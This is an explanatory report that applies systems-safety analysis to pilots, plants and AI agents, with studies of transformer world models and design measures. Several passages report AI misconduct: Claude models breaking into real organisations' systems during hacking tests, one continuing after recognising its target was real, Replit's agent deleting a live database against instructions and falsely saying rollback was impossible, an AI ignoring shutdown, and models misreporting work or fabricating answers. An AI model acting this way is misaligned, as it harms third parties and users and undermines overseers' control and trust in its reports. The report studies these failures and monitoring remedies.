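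Barrett and colleagues sometimes attribute too much to the controller's beliefs. In one scenario, an AI with its own goals ignores a shutdown command, and they classify this as a flaw in the controller's process model. Accurate beliefs might have stopped people from deploying the AI, but would not make it obey. The fault is at least partly in the controlled process, and the paper lists a nearly identical scenario under that category.

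Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. One of the eight hazards they identify is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". They derive three constraints from this hazard. The safeguards must always be strong enough for the model's actual capabilities. If they are not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If the mismatch has already caused losses, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

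The requirement is hard to meet because it refers to the model's actual capabilities, and a company can only match its safeguards to the capabilities it believes the model has. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time would still fail all 100 tests in about one set of tests in 20, but it would succeed about 300 times in 10,000 attempts in real use. The company would need stronger safeguards than its test results seem to justify, or a way to detect successes after release.

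Upgrades can leave people with an outdated understanding of the AI system they supervise. Carlucci and colleagues describe a "model swap discontinuity", in which a company installs a new model while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. They also point out that engineers who review an agent's code usually read the agent's explanation with it, and may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of checking what the code does. The findings of Steyvers and colleagues on long explanations make this plausible, although their participants judged trivia and exam questions, and engineers reviewing code know much more about their subject.

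These studies identify what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public documents and state that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They add that other analysts would probably produce a different list.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had been wrong about its own test environment. It had begun a review after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had broken out of a test and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

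The models were doing exercises that test hacking ability by having a model find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environments, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the internet reachable.

The instruction "no internet access" described the intended setup, and nobody had checked whether the environment matched it. The light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. Anthropic says that checking every possible connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, so the false belief lasted about three months, even though records disproving it already existed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic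 had reached had not noticed anything either.

The models had been given the same false information, but they responded differently to evidence against it.

| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it did as evidence grew that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company in the exercise, which shared its name with a real one | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
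| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Part of a simulated internet | Noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then wrongly concluded that it was not |
| An internal research model (one run) | Simulated computers | Concluded that a system it had entered was real, and stopped |

The earlier test of what a controller would have done with accurate information separates these cases. The research model stopped once it had the right information, so its main error was in its process model. Opus 4.7 had the right information and carried on, which suggests that its rule for choosing actions was also flawed. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it may have been wrong about what the task allowed.

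In the most awkward case, Mythos 5 included the correct rule in its written reasoning but took real features of the internet, and even the date, as evidence that it was in a simulation. It also treated other computers that responded to its actions as part of the exercise. Its actions affected 15 real systems. Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

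Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. The company has an interest in the milder description and has released few details that outsiders could check, though it was discussing an independent review with METR. It suggests that its newer models may respond better to signs that a target is real, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents can't show this.

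## Do AI agents keep accurate models of the world they act on?

Anthropic's models began their tests with a false description of their surroundings. In ordinary use, an AI agent has to build its own picture of what it is acting on. It has to know how that system works and what state it is currently in. An agent that manages files, for example, has to know that deleting a folder also deletes the files inside it, and which folders exist. Leveson's process model includes both kinds of knowledge, but an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

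Knowing the current state of the environment is hard because agents rarely see all of it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the state from the agent's observations, which may reveal only part of it. The agent has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, that general agents contain world models, covers only knowledge of how the environment changes, and it assumes that the agent sees the whole state.

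### The Othello experiments

Early evidence that a network can learn how a domain works from sequences alone came from the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

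The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe got a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Since a network may not use everything a probe can find, they also edited the internal activity until the probe reported a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, although the game itself had not changed.

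Simpler "linear" probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activity, had seemed to fail. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that these probes had been trained to detect the wrong variable. A linear probe that classified each board square as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time, while one that classified it as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move, was right 99.6% of the time. An analyst who defines a process model variable differently from the controller may therefore wrongly conclude that the controller lacks it.

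Later work supports the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Good directions from a bad map

Checking that each move is legal can be a very weak test of whether a program keeps an accurate model of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

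A harder test used transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, built from a map with 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models were trained on the shortest routes or close variants, and another on random walks. On new journeys, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

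Vafa and colleagues then tested the models on different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same onward directions are valid after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. The shortest-route model did this in only about 10% of cases, and the random-walk model in about 50%.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Some streets ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

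Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the models' moves with other legal turns that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of journeys that were still valid when they chose the replacement turns at random.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
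| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The two models look equally good until a detour takes the car off the kind of route that one of them learned from.

### Losing one's place on a good map

The random-walk model's internal map was much better than its directions suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the car was there. They also trained a probe that recovered 89% of the street connections they tested at intersections left out of its training.

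To check that the model used its internal representation of its position, researchers edited that representation to indicate a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time. Without the edit, it never chose that move.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's errors to its record of where the car was. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, so the pattern for one intersection partly activates others. Training almost never included long journeys that were still far from their goal, and during these the signal for the car's true position weakens. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the car actually is.

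This also changes how to interpret the test of two routes to one intersection. Beckmann and colleagues tested 146 such pairs, and 94 failed. In all 146, the correct shared intersection could be read from the model's internal activity after both routes. The failures came later, when the continuation took the car into the unfamiliar conditions in which the model loses track of the car's location.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate under deliberately awkward detours from 63% to 72%. In STAMP's terms, the model correctly represented how the process could change but had the wrong value for its current state. But more than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed, so either the correction was too crude or the wrong position was not the only problem.

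The more favourable result applies only to the random-walk model. In two models trained on shortest routes or variants of them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position for only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. These models also completed almost no detour journeys, so the original conclusion that a model can give good directions from a poor map still holds for them.

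Part of the difficulty may lie in the design of the networks and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task. It also changed the test pairs so that they didn't require longer planning than the training data did. That makes the test a fairer measure of the learned map, but a safety engineer would also want to know how the networks perform on longer journeys.

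The taxi model's errors can also be hard to see. The model represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is often legal anyway. It may then recover its position from its record of earlier turns. This makes the model more robust, but someone who checks only for illegal turns would not notice that it had been wrong about its position.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

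Predicting what a process will do next also does not require a model of the forces behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

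F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

They fine-tuned the model, training it a little further, to output the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the model had already learned Newton's law, but its predicted forces were poor. The researchers then used software to find the formula that best matched the model's forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and three did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

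A model can predict a planet's path in these simulations without representing the force that produces it, because the planet follows a fixed ellipse around its star. Omitting the force matters when someone intervenes, for example by firing a spacecraft's engine, because the old ellipse no longer predicts the path.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was meant to measure. Their alternative was to leave the trained model unchanged and fit a linear formula to its internal activity. The table compares the two methods on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

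| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula applied to the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |
| Linear formula applied to the raw positions, without the model | 0.45 | 65.2% |

The fine-tuning examples all had the same star mass, whereas the original training data had many different masses. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance, which it needed to predict the force.

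Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original models predicted the process badly, and the linear method found almost no useful information about energy in the models. After fine-tuning, a model's energy predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Internò and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the answer during fine-tuning.

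The two studies of orbits tested somewhat different things. The linear formula shows that the model contained information about the force, but the researchers needed the true forces to find it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model would apply that information to a new task, and it did not. An engineer who plans to adapt a model also needs this second kind of test, with examples as varied as the conditions in which the model will work.

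### Keeping track when some facts are hidden

A file agent or a household robot has to track facts it cannot currently see. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested a simple form of this ability in language models. In their test, three people sit in three seats, and the model receives clues about who sits where. The state is the set of seating arrangements still consistent with the clues.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, so any further clue that fit one set should also have fit the other. GPT-4 treated the two sets consistently in only 21% of cases. The model dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better. However, the usual test checks only the final answer, and a correct answer does not show that a model kept track of the possibilities along the way.

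An agent may also guess a missing fact when it should treat it as unknown. OpenAI tested for this when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 by removing the images from a set of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI also measured how often its models misrepresented their own reasoning or actions to users, including by claiming work they had not done. In a large sample of typical ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These are the company's own figures for models it has since replaced. They suggest training can reduce false reports, but even a 2% rate would matter to someone who relies on hundreds of reports a week.

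### The folder that did not exist

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta published an account of how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lost his files. He had asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. The agent's command to create the new folder apparently failed, but the agent continued as though it had succeeded.

The agent then moved the files to a folder that did not exist. In Windows, moving a file to a missing folder can rename the file to the folder's intended name. According to Gupta's reconstruction, each file replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. When the agent could not find the files, it admitted that it had lost them.

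The agent's unsafe control action was moving files to a folder that did not exist. The most likely cause is a flaw in its process model, since it assumed that its earlier command had worked. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise assumed that a command had taken effect. Gupta believes that the agent misread the earlier command's output. If that output did not clearly report the failure, the feedback was also inadequate, and a clearer error message might have prevented the loss.

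The agent seems to have had a second flaw in its model, this one about how the process behaves rather than its current state. An agent that took into account what Windows does when a destination is missing might have checked for the folder first.

### The database that could be restored

The same month, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He wrote in public posts that he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

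The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried it and it worked. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent said it had seen empty results from the database and panicked.

| Event | Likely cause in STPA's terms | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI moves files to a missing folder | Process model flaw: it takes a failed command for a successful one | Whether the output made the failure clear |
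| Replit's agent deletes the live database | Flawed control algorithm: it acts despite an instruction to change nothing | Whether it also took the database to be empty |
| Replit's agent reports that a rollback is impossible | Process model flaw about what the system can do | Whether any stored information lay behind the claim |

The false report also affected a second control loop, in which Lemkin supervised the agent and its reports were part of his feedback. Whatever caused the report, it was dangerous because he might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it.

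Both accounts come from the users who suffered the losses, not from independent investigators. The Gemini case is clearer because the sequence of commands fits the explanation well. In the Replit case, the main evidence for the agent's motive is its own explanation, which is weak evidence.

### Beliefs that engineers can read only indirectly

Such errors are usually called "hallucinations", a term as vague as "loss of situation awareness". A process model variable, such as whether the new folder exists (yes, no or unknown), is more useful to an engineer. It also separates the agent's error about the folder from its error about Windows, and the two may need different solutions.

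The idea is harder to apply when the process model is not separate from the control algorithm, as in other learned controllers. Zhu explains that a single network can learn both to choose actions and to predict their results. A language model can do both by the same task, predicting what comes next in a text.

Engineers can still test what the controller would have done with accurate information by changing the agent's input. They could replay Gupta's task 100 times with the original output and 100 times with a message that the folder does not exist. If the agent lost the files in 40 of the first runs and only 2 of the second, the missing or misread information would be the main cause. If it lost them in 40 runs of each, the fault would lie in how the agent acts on the information it has. Investigators cannot do this with a pilot after an accident, because the pilot remembers what happened.

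Reading the agent's beliefs directly is much harder. The Othello and taxi studies succeeded partly because the researchers knew every possible state of the board or map and could check the probes against the actual state. A general-purpose agent may deal with millions of facts that nobody has fully listed. The black-and-white probes also show that an analyst can fail to find a belief by making a mistake.

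An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. When Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, it gave a plausible account of its behaviour that may not describe the process that led to the deletion. An accident investigator would treat a witness's later explanation with similar caution, although a human witness at least remembers some of what they were thinking.

A false report of success may therefore have several causes:

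- **A false belief.** The agent has the wrong state, as Gemini CLI apparently did after the failed command.
- **No belief.** The agent never tracked the fact and produced the kind of sentence that usually ends such a task.
- **A true belief that did not affect the report.** The agent has the right information but does not use it, or its training rewarded reports that looked successful.

There is some evidence that an AI agent can have accurate information about the world and fail to act on it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can learn a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when needed. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.

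The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer command output could correct a false belief and might prompt an agent to check a fact it had not tracked. It would do little for an agent that has the right information but reports something else, so the person supervising it needs a way to check the result without relying on its report.

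## Which design measures keep a controller's model accurate?

Pilots, robotaxis and AI agents need different equipment, but their process models go wrong in similar ways, so similar measures can keep those models accurate. The table lists a measure for each flaw and the evidence for that measure.

| Flaw in the model | Measure | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The controller takes a command for its result | Measure the result | Accidents, tests on AI agents |
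| The controller accepts a false reading | Compare it with an independent source | Accidents, tests on AI agents |
| The value is out of date | Give each reading a time stamp and an expiry time | Accidents, arithmetic |
| The controller fills a gap with a guess | Allow the value "unknown" and attach a safe action to it | Accidents, one test on AI agents |
| The process changed while the controller was off or someone else was in charge | Update the whole model before acting | Accidents, studies of people who monitor automation |
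| A person is wrong about the automation's mode | Use fewer modes and announce changes | Simulator experiments with pilots and drivers |
| An assumption is no longer true | Record it, with events that trigger a review | Argument |

Most of these measures come from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which supports them largely with examples of accidents and engineering arguments. An accident can show that a flaw is dangerous, but not how well the remedy works or what it costs.

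### Measuring results by independent means

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a direct indication of relief valve position, and Leveson recommends the same for any command that matters for safety. She describes an explosion in a US Air Force system where an operator commanded a relief valve to open. The valve stayed shut, but two lights showed it as open because their circuit detected only the signal at the valve. The operator therefore did not open the backup valve.

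A safety analysis had found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. It overlooked the wiring, which made the backup valve useless because the operator would use it only if the lights showed that the first valve had failed.

A second source of information helps only if the same fault cannot affect both. In June 1980, a faulty chip at the US military's command headquarters replaced zeros with twos in a routine message reporting the number of incoming missiles. The military prepared to retaliate, but officers checked the warning sensors directly, without relying on the faulty equipment, and learned that the sensors had detected nothing.

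On a DC-10 airliner, an engine tore away from the wing and disabled both the controls for the wing's leading edge and several of the warnings to the crew. Leveson thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft if those warnings had worked.

Independent checks take effort, and people tend to remove them. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, originally entered each patient's treatment settings twice, once beside the patient and once at the console. After they complained, the console displayed the first set and the operators only had to press a key to confirm it. They soon pressed the key without checking carefully, so the change removed a way of catching typing errors. The machine later gave several patients massive overdoses, though the accidents had other causes too.

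### When a reading expires

Leveson recommends a time limit on every input, after which the controller treats it as obsolete. The limit follows from the rule that an old reading can be wrong by at most its age times the fastest rate of change. Suppose a controller can tolerate an error of 5 metres in the position of a car that travels at up to 20 metres per second. Then

maximum age = 5 m ÷ 20 m/s = 0.25 s

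Suppose the sensor takes ten readings a second and each takes 0.05 seconds to arrive, so the reading in use is never more than 0.15 seconds old. If one reading goes missing, the previous one is 0.25 seconds old when the next arrives, which is still acceptable. If two in a row go missing, the value expires. With one reading in 100 lost at random, this happens about every 17 minutes.

If the sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, only 4 metres of error are left for the reading's age, and the age limit falls to 0.2 seconds. A single lost reading, which happens about every ten seconds, then makes the value expire. A car that braked or sounded an alarm that often would be unusable, so its designers would need a more reliable sensor or a lower top speed.

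The pseudocode below combines the expiry rule with a cross-check and an "unknown" value.

```
max_age = tolerable_error / fastest_change    # 5 / 20 = 0.25 s

at start-up, after an interruption or at handover:
    value = unknown
    measured_at = now

when a reading arrives:
    if reading.time > measured_at:
        measured_at = reading.time
        if plausible(reading) and agrees_with_second_source(reading):
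            value = reading.value
        else:
            value = unknown

before each command:
    if now - measured_at > max_age:
        value = unknown
    if value == unknown:
        take the safe action and request a new reading
    else:
        choose the command using value
```

The sensor must time-stamp each reading, and its clock must agree with the controller's. If the clocks may differ, the controller can instead measure a reading's age from when it requested the reading, which can only overestimate the age.

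When a value in the process model expires, the controller should treat it as unknown rather than assume the opposite. The Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer's stop signal apparently behaved as if the signal had ended. If its software had treated the signal as unknown, the car could have waited or asked a remote operator for help.

The safe response to a failure in the control loop depends on the command. Leveson distinguishes commands that increase a hazard, such as arming a weapon, from commands that reduce it, such as disarming one. Any failure should block the first kind, while the second kind should have several triggers so that no single failure can prevent it. MCAS, for example, now stays off when its two sensors disagree. Some controllers have no safe default. A thermostat that has lost its sensor could let the house freeze by doing nothing or overheat it by running the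 heater all day. It needs another option, such as giving short bursts of heat and sounding an alarm.

Commands need expiry times too. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit commanded the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic had it locked for maintenance. The command stayed active for several hours, so when the lock came off, the door closed and killed the mechanic.

Operators also need to see how old their information is. One nuclear plant replaced its alarm displays with digital ones. The old screens went blank when they failed, but the new ones froze, and operators did not immediately notice that the alarms had stopped working. An on-screen clock would have given a simple warning by stopping when the display froze.

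### Start-up, interruption and handover

A controller that restarts with its old model operates as if nothing changed while it was off. Leveson considers this a common mistake in software design, and recommends setting every variable that describes the process to "unknown" until new feedback arrives. The controller also needs a limit on how long it waits for that feedback, because without one a computer will wait forever.

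Information that arrives while a controller is off can be lost. A crew at Lexington Airport in Kentucky took off from the wrong runway and crashed, partly because their charts did not show temporary changes to the taxiways. The chart company had received the changes, but its software reported only information that arrived during weekday business hours.

A controller who takes over from another may treat the absence of a message as information. In an incident Leveson describes, an air traffic controller started her shift with a briefing that did not mention one of the aircraft in her area. When the aircraft did not answer her call, she assumed it had already switched to the next controller's radio frequency. The next controller would normally have called her if the aircraft had not checked in, so she took the lack of a call as confirmation. Nobody on the ground was in contact with the aircraft.

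The two controllers on this shift had also recorded handovers differently. One typed a symbol on the screen, while the other ticked a box or relied on memory. A standard mark for every aircraft would have made the missing information visible.

Even a complete briefing may not be enough for someone who has only been watching the automation. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies that found slower reactions and poorer detection after long periods of automation. In one, air traffic controllers who passively monitored recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Leveson therefore recommends keeping people involved in the task, although automation then saves less labour.

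### Fewer modes and noticeable changes

A designer can remove a mode or make it easier to recognise. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead, and drivers often confuse its "armed" and "cancelled" modes. In a typical system, the driver controls the speed in both modes, but has to press "set" to start the automatic control when it is armed and "resume" when it is cancelled.

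In *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, Eom and Lee (2015) propose that two internal states may share one displayed mode only if the same buttons work in both and lead to the same displayed modes. If two states don't meet this condition, designers can display them separately, which gives drivers more modes to learn, or change the machine so that the difference disappears. Eom and Lee tested both versions with drivers in a simulator, and changing the machine produced the more compact, acceptable, effective and safe interface.

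Designers may not always be able to change the machine, because the extra modes may serve a purpose. The display then has to make the current mode hard to mistake. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 crew who entered "33", apparently intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in another mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain. She suggests requiring different entries, such as "3.3" and "3,300", so that each is clear in any mode.

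Pilots are especially likely to miss mode changes they did not command. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reviews two experiments in which instructor pilots flew a simulator that sometimes changed mode by itself. Some pilots had only the usual text display. Others had a more prominent text display, a coloured strip along the bottom of the screens, or a device that vibrated on the wrist.

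Both the visual cues and the vibration improved detection without interfering with flying or with noticing other aircraft. Vibration worked better, with nearly perfect detection even when pilots were busiest, while pilots with the new visual cues still missed a considerable number of changes. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that pilots detected up to 40% more signals with vibration, sometimes more than twice as fast, depending on their workload and the phase of flight.

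Pilots could also tell from the cues which of two kinds of change had occurred. They misinterpreted only 7 of 168 vibrations on the inner or outer wrist and misidentified only 1 of 576 changes signalled with colour. But a real cockpit needs far more than two meanings. Pilots can also notice a change without understanding it, so a vibration might not have helped the Asiana pilot.

### What clearer information costs

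Every new signal takes attention away from the existing ones. Leveson reports that alarms in computerised plants often sound five to seven times an hour, and that operators who have to acknowledge many of them may have little time for anything else. If most alarms are false, operators stop believing them. Designers can reduce false alarms by setting the limits further from normal conditions, but then real alarms come later.

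A reliable signal can also weaken the model it is meant to support. Airliners have a sound that alerts pilots as they approach their chosen altitude. A US government study of thousands of near accidents reported by crews and ground staff recommended disabling the sound on all but a few long flights. Crews had begun to wait for it instead of watching their altitude, and they overshot more often. Such overshoots were rare in bad weather, when crews paid the most attention. These voluntary reports are weaker evidence than an experiment.

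Leveson has similar concerns about displays that predict what a process will do next. If the predictions are usually right, operators may stop making their own and then fail to notice a wrong one. She also cites psychological research suggesting that people remember information better if they have to work out its meaning. A very clear display may therefore help in routine work but leave operators less prepared for an unusual failure. She suggests that such aids should help only when asked, so that operators keep practising their own judgement.

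These drawbacks are a reason to add signals only for the few variables that determine whether a command is safe. A context table can identify those variables.

### Assumptions with a trigger for review

Sensors do not monitor most of the assumptions behind a design. Leveson recommends recording these assumptions next to the decisions that depend on them, because engineers are unlikely to search through volumes of separate safety analyses. She calls for a new or updated analysis when the system or its environment changes, or when engineers reuse a component elsewhere. The table applies this advice to accidents described earlier.

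| Assumption | Event that should trigger a review |
|---|---|
| The catalyst at Moerdijk does not react with ethylbenzene | The catalyst's composition changes |
| A value related to Ariane's horizontal velocity fits in a 16-bit integer | Engineers reuse the software in a faster rocket |
| Pilots will quickly correct an unwanted stabilizer movement | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond |
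| Crews will use the procedure for unreliable airspeed | Reports show that crews are not using it |

The last two triggers depend on feedback about people, which is easier to overlook than a change of catalyst. Someone must also have the authority to act on the trigger. Boeing had the slow test result, and Airbus and Air France had the earlier incidents, but the safety ratings stayed the same. The argument for recording assumptions is still based on accidents, and it is easy to choose the right trigger in hindsight.

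### Reading state back after an agent's commands

AI agents can apply the first measure by checking the state of a system after each command. Gemini CLI, for example, could have checked that the new folder existed before moving files into it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested such checks on commands whose replies could not be trusted. For instance, a request to send a message may time out even though the message was sent, and an agent that tries again will send it twice.

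Their software checks the result before allowing a retry, and the check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It also attaches an identifier to each command so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. A Google Gemini model carried out two simulated office tasks, 25 times under each set of conditions. At the highest fault level, the software reduced runs with duplicate actions from 18 to 5 of 25 on one task and from 19 to 5 on the other. On the first task, which included sending a customer exactly one message, successful runs rose from 16 to 25.

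The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary agent's prompt told it to retry without checking. An agent free to use its own judgement might have checked some results. The software can also give the agent a definite but false answer, because the published procedure returns "failure" if the result is still unknown when the retries run out.

Checking too soon can also mislead, because some databases show the old state for a while after a change. The software therefore waits before checking, and the right waiting time depends on the database.

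### Verifying an agent's answers

A tool can also return incomplete data without an error message. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four AI agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced faults in the tools. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

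A separate experiment tested the effect of an explicit "unknown" by varying what the tool returned while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The rate of false answers fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

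Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a second AI model with ordinary code that compared the agent's answers with the tools' output. The table shows the results.

| | Agent alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| False answers, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| False answers, partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped least with partial data because it checked the answer against the same incomplete rows the agent had used, and the answer was the correct sum of those rows. It also started only after an error message, which partial data do not produce. A separate count of the rows in the original file would probably have revealed the problem. Telling the agents not to invent values did not help, because they had not noticed that anything was missing.

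The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. It also rejected some correct answers, and one of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers with it. An earlier version, which asked a model to judge whether an answer was invented, had rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Checking answers with code that compares numbers seems better than asking a second model to judge them, but it works only when an answer contains something to compare.

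### Drift warnings and update notices

Tests on past records, such as the study of Toronto hospitals by Subasri and colleagues, give some support for monitoring the inputs of learned systems. The case for telling users about updates is more speculative. Hong and colleagues list upgrading a model without enough analysis as an unsafe control action for their hiking app, because developers may rely on a new version's improvements without checking how it works with the rest of the system. They argue this point but did not test a remedy.

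A useful update notice would need to identify where the system has got worse, because overall accuracy can rise even as new errors appear, as happened to the clerk with the invoices. Developers could find these cases by running both versions on the same examples and listing those that only the old version gets right. If the new errors follow no pattern, keeping the old version may be safer.
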